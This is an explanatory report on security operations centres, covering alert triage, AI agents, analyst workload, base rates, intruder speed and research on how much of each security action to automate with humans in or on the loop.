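# Human Operators in Automated Security Operations: Explanations, Limits on Action and the Safe Degree of Automation

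## What a security operations centre does and how its tools came to act alone

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that monitor an organisation's computer systems, investigate alerts and respond to attacks. An alert is a message from a detection tool that some activity may be an attack. Many large organisations run their own centre, and others buy the service from a provider. MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from an American non-profit company, treats incident handling as the core of the job and lists further duties, such as managing known software weaknesses and studying likely attackers.

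In a security operations centre, software has long collected the evidence while people judged it and acted on it. Scripts then took over some routine responses. Now agents investigate alerts and sometimes act on them. An agent is software built on a language model that chooses its own steps and uses tools to pursue a goal. Whoever runs a centre has to decide how much an agent may do without human involvement, and that depends first on what the work consists of.

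### One alert from detection to review

In an invented case, somebody repeatedly tries and fails to log in remotely to an employee's account. Then a login succeeds from an internet address that the account has never used. Soon afterwards, a large volume of data leaves the employee's machine for an outside server.

At first no person notices. The login service and the machine record each event in a log, a central system gathers the logs, and a rule in that system matches the pattern and raises an alert. Centres learn of most incidents through alerts like this. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a survey of 444 practitioners, found that 86% discover incidents through alerts from individual machines, 78% through alerts from the central log system, and 63% by searching for them.

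The next step is triage, the first check of an alert, which ends with the analyst closing it or passing it on for investigation. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) studied a university's SOC for fourteen months for *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, and two of them worked regular shifts as analysts. An analyst there looks up the outside address in services that record which addresses have a bad reputation, then searches the logs for the internal machine that communicated with it. Another lookup matches that machine's temporary network address to a device, and a further one matches the device to a named owner. Each query depends on the result of the previous one. Because the systems aren't connected, the analyst spends much of the shift copying values between browser tabs and only a small part of it making judgements.

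The judgement can still be hard. The employee may be travelling and have mistyped a password, and the transfer may be a backup. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed a SOC manager whose language model kept flagging the nightly backups as suspected data theft, because large encrypted transfers at night fit both. Judging harmless activity malicious in this way is a false positive. Closing the alert on a real theft would be a false negative.

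If the analyst passes the case on, an investigator checks what the account did after the login, which files left the machine, and whether the same outside address has tried other accounts. A phone call to the employee may settle the question. If the investigator judges the login hostile, the next step is containment, which means stopping the attack from spreading, for example by locking the account or cutting the machine off the network. If that judgement is wrong, an innocent employee loses access in the middle of the working day. Afterwards the team reviews the case, writes it up and adjusts the detection rule if it fired too late or on too little evidence.

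Many centres divide these stages among three tiers of analyst. In the online checklist *Security Operations*, tier 1 analysts triage alerts and filter out false positives. Tier 2 analysts investigate in depth, connect evidence from different sources and carry out containment. Tier 3 analysts examine malicious software, do forensic work and hunt for attackers who have not triggered an alert. The division varies (Thurner and colleagues put hunting in tier 2), but tier 1 handles triage nearly everywhere, and people usually enter the profession there. At the university, most of the analysts were students who worked ten to twenty hours a week.

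### From fixed scripts to agents

The central log system is called SIEM, for security information and event management. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), it collects logs from across the network, compares them with a baseline of normal activity and applies rules to find departures from it. Analysts also search it by hand. Endpoint monitoring records which programs ran on an individual laptop or server and what they connected to. MITRE rates endpoint data as generally clearer evidence of an intrusion than network traffic. In the invented case, the network logs would show that data left the machine, and the endpoint tool could show which program sent it.

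Neither tool needs the power to change anything to do this. That power came with SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response), software that runs playbooks, which are scripted responses to specified events. When a particular login alert fires on an ordinary user's account, for example, a playbook might lock the account, end its open sessions and notify the analyst on duty. The Australian guidance lists quarantining a system, blocking traffic and revoking credentials among the responses that centres automate. Tools therefore acted without a person well before language models arrived, and it was already known that a badly configured platform can misclassify normal behaviour as an incident and shut down a working service. For that reason, the Australian Signals Directorate considers SOAR usually unsuitable for organisations without an established log system or an experienced team.

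Adding more scripts does not fully reproduce an analyst's judgement, which takes into account what the business does, who the user is and what usually happens on the network at that hour. In *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers*, Albanese, Ou and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed rules can rarely capture how analysts connect such evidence, because analysts struggle to put much of what they know into words.

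*The Evolution of Agentic AI in Cybersecurity* (2025) defines an agent by its use of a language model as planner or controller. The model calls tools, keeps track of intermediate results and works within a larger workflow. In the university agent that Banstola and colleagues built, the model is given a ticket, writes out what information is still missing, calls a tool to fetch it, and repeats these steps with each new result until it can draft a report. If one query shows that the suspicious address belongs to a hotel, the model might next check whether the employee is travelling, which a playbook would do only if its author had anticipated that case.

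A tool's freedom to choose its own steps is separate from its power to act, though product descriptions tend to conflate the two. The university's agent chooses its own lookups but has read-only access, so a mistaken run wastes an investigation without changing anything on the network. The playbook doesn't choose any of its steps, but it can lock an account.

When an agent replaces a script, the analyst has to check different things. A field technology officer at the security company Splunk observes in TechRadar's *Trust and judgement* that when a script goes wrong, the cause is usually easy to find, such as a misfired rule or a missing data source. A script handles the same input the same way every time, so one careful test is a good guide to the next run. Albanese and colleagues point out that a language model can produce different outputs from identical inputs, and that some outputs contain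 invented facts. Testing an agent therefore gives an error rate, and the analyst has to check in each case which lookups the agent made, which it skipped and whether the evidence supports the verdict.

Banstola and colleagues describe one failure that shows why. An alert fired because a Windows machine had contacted a harmless public service that some malicious programs also use. The alert included, as background, a link to one such program. The agent's draft reported the program as though it were on the machine, even while noting that no matching process had been found there. The error was not apparent from the prose alone, so an analyst had to compare the draft with the evidence to find it.

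A more common problem was missing local knowledge. Fifteen alerts concerned a kind of network tunnel that looks odd in isolation, and the agent marked them all uncertain. The analysts closed them as benign because students on a university network set up such tunnels all the time. The agent lacked the base rate, the share of alerts that are real attacks, and none of its tools could supply it.

### The person's place and the person's trust

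Three terms describe people's role when a tool can act. With a human in the loop, the tool proposes an action, such as locking an account, and waits for an analyst to approve or refuse it. With a human on the loop, the tool locks the account by itself while a person watches and can stop or reverse it. With a human out of the loop, nobody is in a position to intervene, and people learn of the lock afterwards from the records or from the employee who was locked out. A centre can choose a different arrangement for each action. In PCQuest's *Agentic AI in cybersecurity*, Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos recommends a similar mix, with direct approval for some decisions and supervised automation for others. However, a human on the loop may have less control than the term suggests, because a supervisor with dozens of other alerts open may not notice a problem until after data has been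 stolen.

Whether the person's presence helps depends on how that person relies on the tool. Psychologists studied this kind of reliance in cockpits and control rooms long before SOCs did. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent (a machine or another person) will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust guides reliance, which is a behaviour, but does not fully determine it. For example, an analyst short of time may rely on a tool she doubts.

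Calibrated trust matches how reliable a tool is on the case at hand, and it leads people to use the tool appropriately. When people trust a tool beyond what it can do, they rely on it too much, which Parasuraman and Riley called misuse in 1997. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene while a faulty navigation system let it drift off course for 24 hours. The opposite failure is disuse, where people neglect a tool that would have helped. Parasuraman and Riley say that disuse is commonly caused by false alarms, which are often numerous because designers set the alarm threshold without considering the base rate. Disuse is an everyday hazard in a SOC, where most alerts are harmless.

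Lee and See add that trust can apply to a whole tool or, more specifically, to its separate functions. This matters for agents because an analyst may have good reason to accept an agent's log searches but poor reason to accept its verdicts.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or the absence of one, instead of checking for oneself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how people overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag and act on its wrong advice. In the invented case, an analyst might never look at the login because no alert fired, or might close the alert because the agent's draft labelled it benign. Workload makes inattention more likely. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency towards automation appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's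 attention, as they typically do during a SOC shift.

### Bainbridge's argument

Even perfectly calibrated trust would not solve a problem that Bainbridge (1983) identified in industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of the rest, including abnormal situations. Meanwhile, the operator loses the practice that would help with them. Manual skills deteriorate without use, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice because knowledge of how the process behaves develops only through use and feedback. An operator who takes over suddenly also lacks a current picture of the plant, which manual operators used to arrive up to half an hour early to build. Taking over requires more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong.

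Watching the machine is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. If the computer makes decisions faster than a person can and takes more factors into account, the person cannot follow those decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. She concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

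Bainbridge allows that frequent alarms keep an operator in practice, and a SOC has many alarms, but a centre would hand the routine ones to an agent first. Analysts learn what harmless logins look like by closing many harmless login alerts, so an analyst who sees only the cases the agent could not settle has less to compare them with. The Splunk officer in TechRadar expects junior analysts to meet higher-level decisions earlier in their careers. That may happen, but on Bainbridge's account analysts develop the judgement for such decisions by handling routine cases. Her examples are process plants and aircraft, so her paper does not show how quickly a security analyst's skill would fade.

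### What centres delegate in late 2026

Vendors describe nearly complete delegation. In October, Help Net Security's *Abstract links automated response actions directly to SIEM detection rules* (2026) relayed the announcement of a product that investigates every alert in the queue and starts containment as soon as a detection rule matches. This rule-based trigger makes the containment similar to the old playbook, although the company's models also feed their triage decisions into the response. On 30 November, an advertisement for Palo Alto Networks, Mynavi News' *AIが仕掛けるサイバー攻撃の進化に対応するには* (2026), presented agents that carry a case from investigation through to response while analysts supervise and direct them. Both describe what the products can do, but not how many customers allow them to do it.

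Surveys come closer to that question, but they disagree.

| Survey | Respondents | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| Crowley for the SANS Institute, June 2026 | 444 practitioners | 79% use AI or machine-learning tools; 36% have them in a defined workflow |
| Prophet Security, August 2026 | 250 leaders and practitioners | 40% run AI in their SOC; 56% are evaluating or piloting it |
| Strike48, second half of 2026 | 534 security and IT leaders | 74% have deployed agents |

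The Prophet Security figures come from Kohgadai (2026), in *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, and those of Strike48, a security start-up, from Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows*. The two companies asked different questions, and an analyst who pastes a log into a chatbot uses AI but has hardly deployed an agent. Both companies also have a commercial interest in the results. Strike48's more useful finding is that, even in a vendor's survey, the most common arrangement keeps a human in the loop. 47% of teams reported having people carry out the actions or approve them beforehand, 23% let agents act within set boundaries, and only 30% let them act with high or full autonomy.

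Interviews with 25 practitioners in 17 organisations give a similar picture. Thurner and colleagues conducted them between January 2025 and April 2026, so some of the opinions predate the current models. Most practitioners valued language models for reports and for summaries of intelligence about attackers, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detection and incident analysis. Among the exceptions, the security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had already automated parts of incident response, including triage of "impossible traveler" alerts, which fire when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. Analysts disagreed about going further. One considered automated action too risky, while another thought delay was more dangerous, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day.

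Direct observation of agents at work is much scarcer. The most detailed example is the university study, which covers 108 tickets that six experienced analysts chose to run through the agent between late April and the end of July 2026. The analysts reused some or all of the agent's text on 98 tickets. They kept its verdict on 72 and its recommendation on 74. On the other 34, they deleted the action it had proposed and filed the case as needing none. This looks like the specific trust that Lee and See describe, because the analysts accepted the agent's evidence more readily than its judgement. Whether that trust was also calibrated is unknown, because nobody independently re-examined the tickets and the analysts had read the agent's draft before they decided. The agent had read-only access, so the study also does not show how these analysts would have fared if it could have locked the accounts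 itself.

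## Measuring the analysts' workload and the time an attack allows

Before a security operations centre lets an agent close alerts or lock accounts, it has to find out how much work its analysts leave undone and how quickly an intruder can do damage. A backlog of unopened alerts is a reason to automate triage, and fast intruders are a reason to automate containment, where a mistake does more harm.

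### What to count

The number of incidents handled, which most centres report, is of little help here. In the 2026 SANS survey, Crowley found that 70% of respondents report this count, which has been the most common measure for ten years and is the one centres most often use to set budgets. A rising count may mean that the team catches more or that more attackers are trying. Crowley would rather see centres measure the time from detection to containment, how thoroughly the team removed the intruder, and whether the incident was avoidable.

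The useful figures for a decision about automation are the number of alerts per day, the base rate (the share of alerts that are real attacks), the minutes an analyst spends on each alert, and the share of alerts that nobody examines. The ticket system can supply all of these except the base rate. Analysts tend to open the alerts that look serious first, so attacks are probably more common among opened alerts than among the rest. An unbiased estimate of the base rate requires a large random sample of all alerts. If 1% of alerts are real, a random sample of 500 would contain about five real ones, but could by chance contain two or nine.

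These figures don't measure how demanding the work feels. The standard questionnaire for that is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task or a shift, a person gives a rating from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, where a high score means poor performance. For each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, the person then picks the one that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times it was picked, from 0 to 5. Each rating is multiplied by its weight, and the overall score is the sum of these products divided by 15.

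Suppose an analyst rates time pressure 85 (weight 5), frustration 80 (weight 4), mental demand 70 (weight 3), effort 65 (weight 2), performance 40 (weight 1) and physical demand 5 (weight 0). The weighted score is 1,125 / 15 = 75. Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and average the six ratings, which gives 57.5 here, so a centre should choose one method and keep to it.

When a team adopts a new tool, the separate ratings are more informative than the total. An agent that clears the easy alerts should lower time pressure, but it may raise mental demand because only the difficult alerts remain. A low score does not prove that the work is going well, since an analyst can feel comfortable while missing attacks.

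### What centres report

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 in seven SOCs, before agents of the present kind were in use. The figure in the title comes from one lead analyst, whose team still had to look at every alert. Most of that 99% were what another interviewee called benign triggers, where the rule matches exactly what its author intended but the activity is legitimate. One customer sold a type of furniture called a drop table. Each sale set off the rule for SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a web form, because "drop table" is also the command that deletes a database table. The analysts couldn't switch the rule off without missing real attacks.

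This matters for automation because a badly written rule needs rewriting, whereas a benign trigger requires whoever judges the alert to know that the customer sells furniture. The university's agent lacked this kind of local knowledge.

The base rate of real threats also varied widely. One survey participant found one actual threat in every 100 alerts investigated, while another judged 50 in every 200 alerts legitimate. The rate can be far lower among raw network alerts. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 115 million alerts that one American supercomputing centre logged over four years, or roughly 79,000 a day. Yang's (2024) slides list 227 reports of true attacks there over two decades, about one a month.

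The newest figures on workload come mostly from companies that sell AI tools to SOCs. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a Dropzone AI survey in which 55% of alerts were never investigated and only 2% of organisations fully investigated every alert. Vectra AI's results appear in TechIntelPro's *Vectra AI 2026 Report Reveals Persistent Gap* (2026). TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) describes a study that Crogl paid the Ponemon Institute to conduct, and Crogl's *New Research Reveals Enterprises Investigate Just 37% of Daily Security Alerts* (2026) gives the number of respondents. The Prophet Security figures are again from Kohgadai.

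| Company behind the survey | Average alerts per day | Share not investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Vectra AI, February 2026 (1,450 respondents) | 2,992 | 63% |
| Crogl, March 2026 (649 respondents) | 4,330 | 63% |
| Prophet Security, August 2026 (250 respondents) | about 1,000 | 28% |
| Dropzone AI, November 2026 | – | 55% |

All four companies gain from a large number in the last column. The numbers also depend on what respondents mean by investigating. In the Crogl study, seven people handle the average organisation's alerts and investigate 37% of them, which comes to about 229 alerts per person per day, or two minutes each in an eight-hour shift. Kohgadai reports that a thorough investigation takes 75 minutes on average. These two figures can't describe the same activity. A centre that wants to compare itself with either survey should first write down what it counts as investigating an alert.

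Averages can also mislead because a few very busy centres pull them up. The median respondent to Prophet Security's survey had only about 100 alerts a day, while the average was about ten times that. At ten minutes per alert, three analysts could split 100 alerts and finish in under six hours, so such a centre may not need an agent for triage.

However, a count of alerts can understate the work. Help Net Security's *Gartner* (2026) also reports, from the Prophet Security survey, that up to 40% of organisations had switched off detection rules because nobody had time for the alerts. The alerts those rules would have raised never enter the backlog. In the same survey, 60% of respondents said that an alert they had missed or never investigated later proved material.

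### Why people miss rare attacks

Analysts can open an alert and still misjudge it. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a working SOC real alerts from their own centre and asked whether each pointed to a true security problem. The employees were right in 83% of cases. However, they judged a small set of alerts with a researcher present, and their accuracy may differ on an ordinary shift, which is longer and duller.

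Shift length matters because of the vigilance decrement, the fading of attention that Bainbridge noted in people who watch a quiet display. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* describes how Mackworth studied it by having people watch a clock and respond whenever the hand jumped. According to *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense*, the decline can begin in under 20 minutes even for a trained and motivated network analyst, and attackers can induce it by flooding the log system with harmless signals.

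These results may transfer poorly to triage. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments are brief, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. An alert in a queue also stays, so the vigilance decrement probably matters less to an analyst working through a queue than to one who watches an agent and has to catch its mistakes as they happen.

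People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if the target stays in view. Psychologists study this low-prevalence effect by asking people to find a target among similar objects. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites the original experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that professionals also miss rare targets, with miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, although difficult images must account for some of those misses.

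*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect in terms of signal detection theory, which separates a person's sensitivity (how well they can tell targets from everything else) from their criterion (how much evidence they want before they answer "present"). Rarity mostly shifts the criterion, so people can still tell targets from distractors but want more evidence before they report a target.

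Some of that shift is reasonable. If 1% of alerts are real and a missed attack costs the same as a wasted investigation, an analyst minimises errors by declaring an attack only when the evidence is at least 99 times as likely under an attack as under harmless activity. But a missed attack usually costs far more. If it costs 99 times as much, the analyst should declare an attack whenever the evidence is more likely under an attack than under harmless activity. An analyst who adjusts for the rarity of attacks but not for the cost of missing one will close too many alerts.

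Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) propose mind wandering as a simpler explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Their 60 participants each searched 1,420 displays for a T among L shapes, and the T appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. After a quarter of the displays, the experimenters asked whether the participant had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the increase in misses when targets were rare. If boredom also makes analysts' minds wander, varied work might help them more than reminders to be careful.

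It isn't clear how strong the effect would be in a SOC, where people read text and run queries instead of scanning pictures. Caruso and colleagues review several experiments in which the effect appeared only when participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. Analysts often never learn this after closing an alert, which might make the effect weaker. But Dewis and colleagues found the effect without giving feedback. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to counter the effect. Only inserting short bursts of common targets with feedback raised detection, and it also raised false alarms.

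Alert fatigue is the loss of responsiveness that comes from too many alerts, most of them harmless. Alahmadi and colleagues recall the theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target in 2013. A newly installed tool detected the malware, and a SOC in Bangalore passed the alert to another in Minneapolis, which took no action. Target's staff had also disabled the function that would have deleted the malware automatically. Alahmadi and colleagues think scepticism about the tool may explain the inaction, and note that most SOCs avoid automated decisions because false positives have destroyed their trust.

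The Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* describes an attempt to measure fatigue in 148 people, who each investigated an alert about publicly accessible cloud storage and then one about failed logins. The completeness of their investigations fell from the first case to the second, by 29% among those working unaided and by 16% among those using Dropzone AI's tool. Dropzone AI was a partner in the study, and since the cases differed, some of the drop may come from a harder second case. Investigating two alerts is also far less work than a week of shifts.

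### An illustrative centre

A hypothetical centre shows how these quantities combine. It receives 2,000 alerts a day, of which 20 are real, so its base rate is 1%. Examining one alert takes 10 minutes. Each of the centre's twelve analysts spends 6 hours a day on alerts and the rest of the shift on meetings, reports and training.

The analysts have 12 × 6 = 72 hours, or 4,320 minutes, which is enough for 432 alerts, or 22% of the total. If they picked alerts at random, they would open about four of the 20 real ones. Severity ratings should improve on that, but measuring the improvement requires sampling the unopened alerts. The centre would need 56 analysts to examine everything. Its twelve are more than many centres have. In *SANS SOC Survey 2025*, Crowley (2025) found that the most common answer to how many people a SOC needs was ten, and that 79% of centres run around the clock. SANS Institute's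 *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), which the company TandemTrace sponsored, similarly calculates that 4,500 alerts at 10 minutes each would occupy nearly 94 analysts working without breaks.

Now the centre adds a tool that flags 95% of real alerts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. It passes on 19 of the 20 real alerts and 99 of the 1,980 harmless ones, 118 in all. It closes the other 1,882, one of which is real. The analysts need just under 20 hours for the 118 alerts and have 52 hours left, some of which they could use to audit closed alerts.

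This is a large improvement, but a manager who hears "95%" may misread it. Only 19 of the 118 flagged alerts are real, which is 16%. The general formula, with all quantities written as fractions, is:

share of flagged alerts that are real = (detection rate × base rate) / (detection rate × base rate + false-flag rate × (1 − base rate))

The probability that a flagged alert is a real attack is therefore 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0495) = 0.16, so an analyst who trusted every flag would be wrong about five times out of six. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because the tool is right on 1,900 of 2,000 alerts, or 95%, while a tool that closed every alert without checking it would be right on 99% and catch no attacks.

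The same tool performs very differently at another base rate. The table varies only the share of alerts that are real, with the 2,000 alerts and both error rates held fixed. The 1% and 25% rows match the rates for the two participants in the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues.

| Base rate | Real alerts per day | Alerts passed on | Share of those that are real | Real alerts closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
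| 0.1% | 2 | 102 | 2% | 1 every ten days |
| 1% | 20 | 118 | 16% | 1 a day |
| 25% | 500 | 550 | 86% | 25 a day |

At a base rate of 25%, the tool would pass on more alerts than the twelve analysts can examine and would still close 25 real ones every day. A vendor's detection rate is therefore of little use to a buyer who doesn't know the base rate at the centre where the tool will run.

The tool also changes how often an analyst sees a real alert. Without it, each analyst examines 36 alerts a day and sees a real one about every three days. With it, each examines about ten a day and sees one or two real ones, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect. Real alerts are much rarer among the closed ones. An analyst who checked 36 of those a day would come across a real one about every 52 days, and might well miss it after so many harmless alerts.

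A tool that wrongly closes one real alert a day may let fewer than one attack a day succeed, because an intrusion often sets off several alerts and the tool may flag another. These extra alerts only help if the tool's errors are independent. If it has learned to treat a certain kind of login as harmless, it may close every alert from the same intruder.

### How fast intruders move

An intruder who has entered one machine usually tries to reach others, a step called lateral movement. Breakout time is the interval between the first access and that step. The endpoint-protection vendor CrowdStrike reports an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025 and a fastest case of 27 seconds, according to TechFinitive's *CrowdStrike’s 2026 Global Threat Report*. AlgeriaTech's *The Speed Metric That Should Terrify Every CISO* gives the company's earlier averages as 84 minutes in 2022, 62 in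 2023 and 48 in 2024. The *2026 Annual Cyber-Threat Report* from ReliaQuest, which sells security-operations software, gives an average of 34 minutes, also down from 48. In its fastest cases, intruders reached another machine after 4 minutes and extracted data after 6.

Palo Alto Networks, whose products automate SOC work, measures the time to data theft instead. AlgeriaTech reports that intruders needed 72 minutes in the fastest quarter of the company's cases. Palo Alto Networks' *Incident Response Report* (2026) draws on more than 750 incidents in which the SOC had already called for help, so it omits attacks that a centre stopped by itself. Anderson's *The New SLA* cites an even shorter figure, 22 seconds, from the security company Mandiant. This is the time before one criminal group hands its access to another, not a breakout time.

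These companies all sell faster detection or response, and none of their samples is representative of intrusions in general. Breakout time can be measured only when the intruder reaches a second machine. Still, CrowdStrike and ReliaQuest found similar averages, and half an hour is a reasonable planning figure for a typical fast-moving criminal. The 27-second case shows that a much faster breakout is possible, but not how often a centre should expect one.

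Many centres are slower than that. Kohgadai reports that an alert waits 55 minutes on average before an analyst picks it up, and the investigation then takes another 75 minutes. By then the average intruder in either company's data has long since reached a second machine. The intruder also has a head start, because breakout time is measured from the first access and the alert may come later. *Two-thirds of cyber threats still require manual resolution* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a survey by the security company ExtraHop in which 49% of respondents noticed ransomware only when the attackers were stealing data or later.

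SecurityBrief UK reports ReliaQuest's claim that organisations using AI and automation can contain a threat within 4 minutes, while manual work takes up to 16 hours. The comparison favours what the company sells and omits an intermediate option, in which a tool does the triage and a person decides on containment.

That option can be tested on the illustrative centre, where 72 analyst-hours a day keep three people on alerts at all times. Without the tool, 83 alerts arrive each hour and the three can examine 18, so most real alerts are never opened and the intruder's speed hardly matters. With the tool, about five alerts an hour reach them, and somebody is usually free to start at once. An analyst could then reach a first verdict about ten minutes after the tool passes the alert on. That is within the half-hour average if the alert fired early and nobody has to wait long for approval. A 75-minute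 investigation would not fit, so the analyst would have to decide from the triage evidence whether to lock the account.

Even this arrangement is too slow to stop an intruder who moves to a second machine after 4 minutes. The centre would have to either let the tool contain the threat by itself or accept that the intruder will reach the second machine. The better choice depends on how much harm a wrong lock would do.

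## Choosing how much to automate for each kind of action

A centre has to choose a degree of automation for each kind of action rather than for a whole tool, because the harm from a mistake differs so much between actions. The degree of automation is how much of a task the machine does, from gathering information to deciding and acting. Wrongly locking a receptionist's account means a phone call and perhaps an hour of work, while wrongly locking the account that runs the payroll could delay everybody's wages.

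### Four functions with separate levels

The usual vocabulary for this choice comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which divides a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. Designers can automate each function to a different level, from fully manual to fully automatic.

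A ten-level scale describes how far the deciding function is automated. At level 1 the person gets no help. At level 4 the machine suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, an arrangement called human in the loop. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action, and at level 7 the machine acts and then reports what it did. Both levels put the human on the loop. At level 10 the machine decides and acts without human involvement.

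In the invented case of the suspicious login, gathering means fetching the login records and finding out who owns the machine. Analysing means working out whether the employee might be travelling. Deciding means choosing to lock the account, and acting means locking it. A playbook automates the acting but almost none of the analysis, while the university's read-only agent automates the gathering and analysing but not the acting.

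Parasuraman and colleagues would judge a proposed level of automation mainly by its effect on the people who work with the machine, such as their workload and situation awareness, and secondarily by the machine's reliability and the consequences of wrong actions. That order makes sense for gathering and analysing information, but it seems backwards for containment, because wrongly isolating a payment server hurts customers however alert the analysts are.

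### What happens when a highly automated tool fails

The more a machine does, the worse its failures may be, because the person who has to step in knows less about what is going on. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. Their 2014 meta-analysis tested the idea on 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

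Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis used rankings. It ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and again by result, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. The table gives the average agreement, where +1 means the rankings match perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Outcome | Experiments that measured it | Average correlation with degree of automation |
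|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better routine work but worse work once people had to take over. The workload result is uncertain because workload ratings fell with more automation in six experiments, rose in two and showed no relation in four.

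The drawbacks were greatest where automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments where this happened, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. A possible reason is that people have to keep track of the situation when they choose the action themselves. The results seem to support letting an agent investigate but not decide, though the −0.90 is weak evidence for a rule because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown.

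*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment with similar results, in which 204 students directed simulated air traffic. For half of them, the software highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students worked out which pairs would come too close. For the other half, the software moved the aircraft apart by itself. Both versions missed 6 of the 30 conflicts. The students who had only the highlighting resolved these missed conflicts faster. In both groups, students resolved fewer of them when their workload or fatigue was above their own average, so security centres that rely on tired analysts to catch an agent's mistakes may have the same problem.

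The one prominent test on professionals, rather than students in a laboratory, had a different result. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, studied expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. They found no sign that more automation made the operators worse at handling failures, and concluded that the lumberjack model has little to offer designers of complex systems. In a separate reply to another researcher, they agree that models based on stages of human information processing may not describe how operators behave in such systems.

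Wickens and colleagues object that the simulator study tested a stuck valve in the plant, while the software that guided the operators kept working. The study also did not measure routine performance and had only eight crews in each condition, and the operators reported feeling more out of touch as automation increased. The objection about the valve is a good one, but the study is still relevant to security. An attack on the network resembles the stuck valve, and an agent that misreads the attack resembles a failure of the guiding software. More automation may well help analysts deal with the attack but make them less able to notice the agent's error. Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody has settled whether the effect holds in real work.

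There are two further reasons to be cautious about applying these findings to agents. In the meta-analysis, a failure was a complete breakdown, after which people did the task by hand, whereas an agent that confidently closes the wrong alert gives no sign that it has failed. Also, according to *GenAI as Complete Cognitive Automation for Untrained Users at Population Scale* (2026), generative AI automates all four functions at once, while researchers established the classic effects only in trained operators working in bounded domains. SOC analysts are trained, but an agent that can investigate anything on a network has a much less bounded domain than software that highlights aircraft.

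Keeping everything manual is not the safe choice either. *Teammates Instead of Tools* reports an experiment in which people worked with several software agents. Participants correctly identified fewer targets by hand than when the software asked for their consent or acted unless they vetoed it.

### What should decide the level

Researchers have proposed several frameworks for SOCs, which differ in what they let decide the level. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, make trust do most of the work. They define five levels. At level 0 analysts do everything, at level 1 the tool advises, and at level 2 it acts after approval. At level 3 it acts by itself under supervision, and at level 4 people only audit it. A formula gives the degree of autonomy A, between 0 and 1:

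A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

C is the complexity of the task, R is its risk and T is the trust in the tool, each between 0 and 1. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ apply to complexity and risk. Human involvement is 1 − A, where A is the degree of automation. Trust is a weighted average of the tool's explainability, past performance and certainty.

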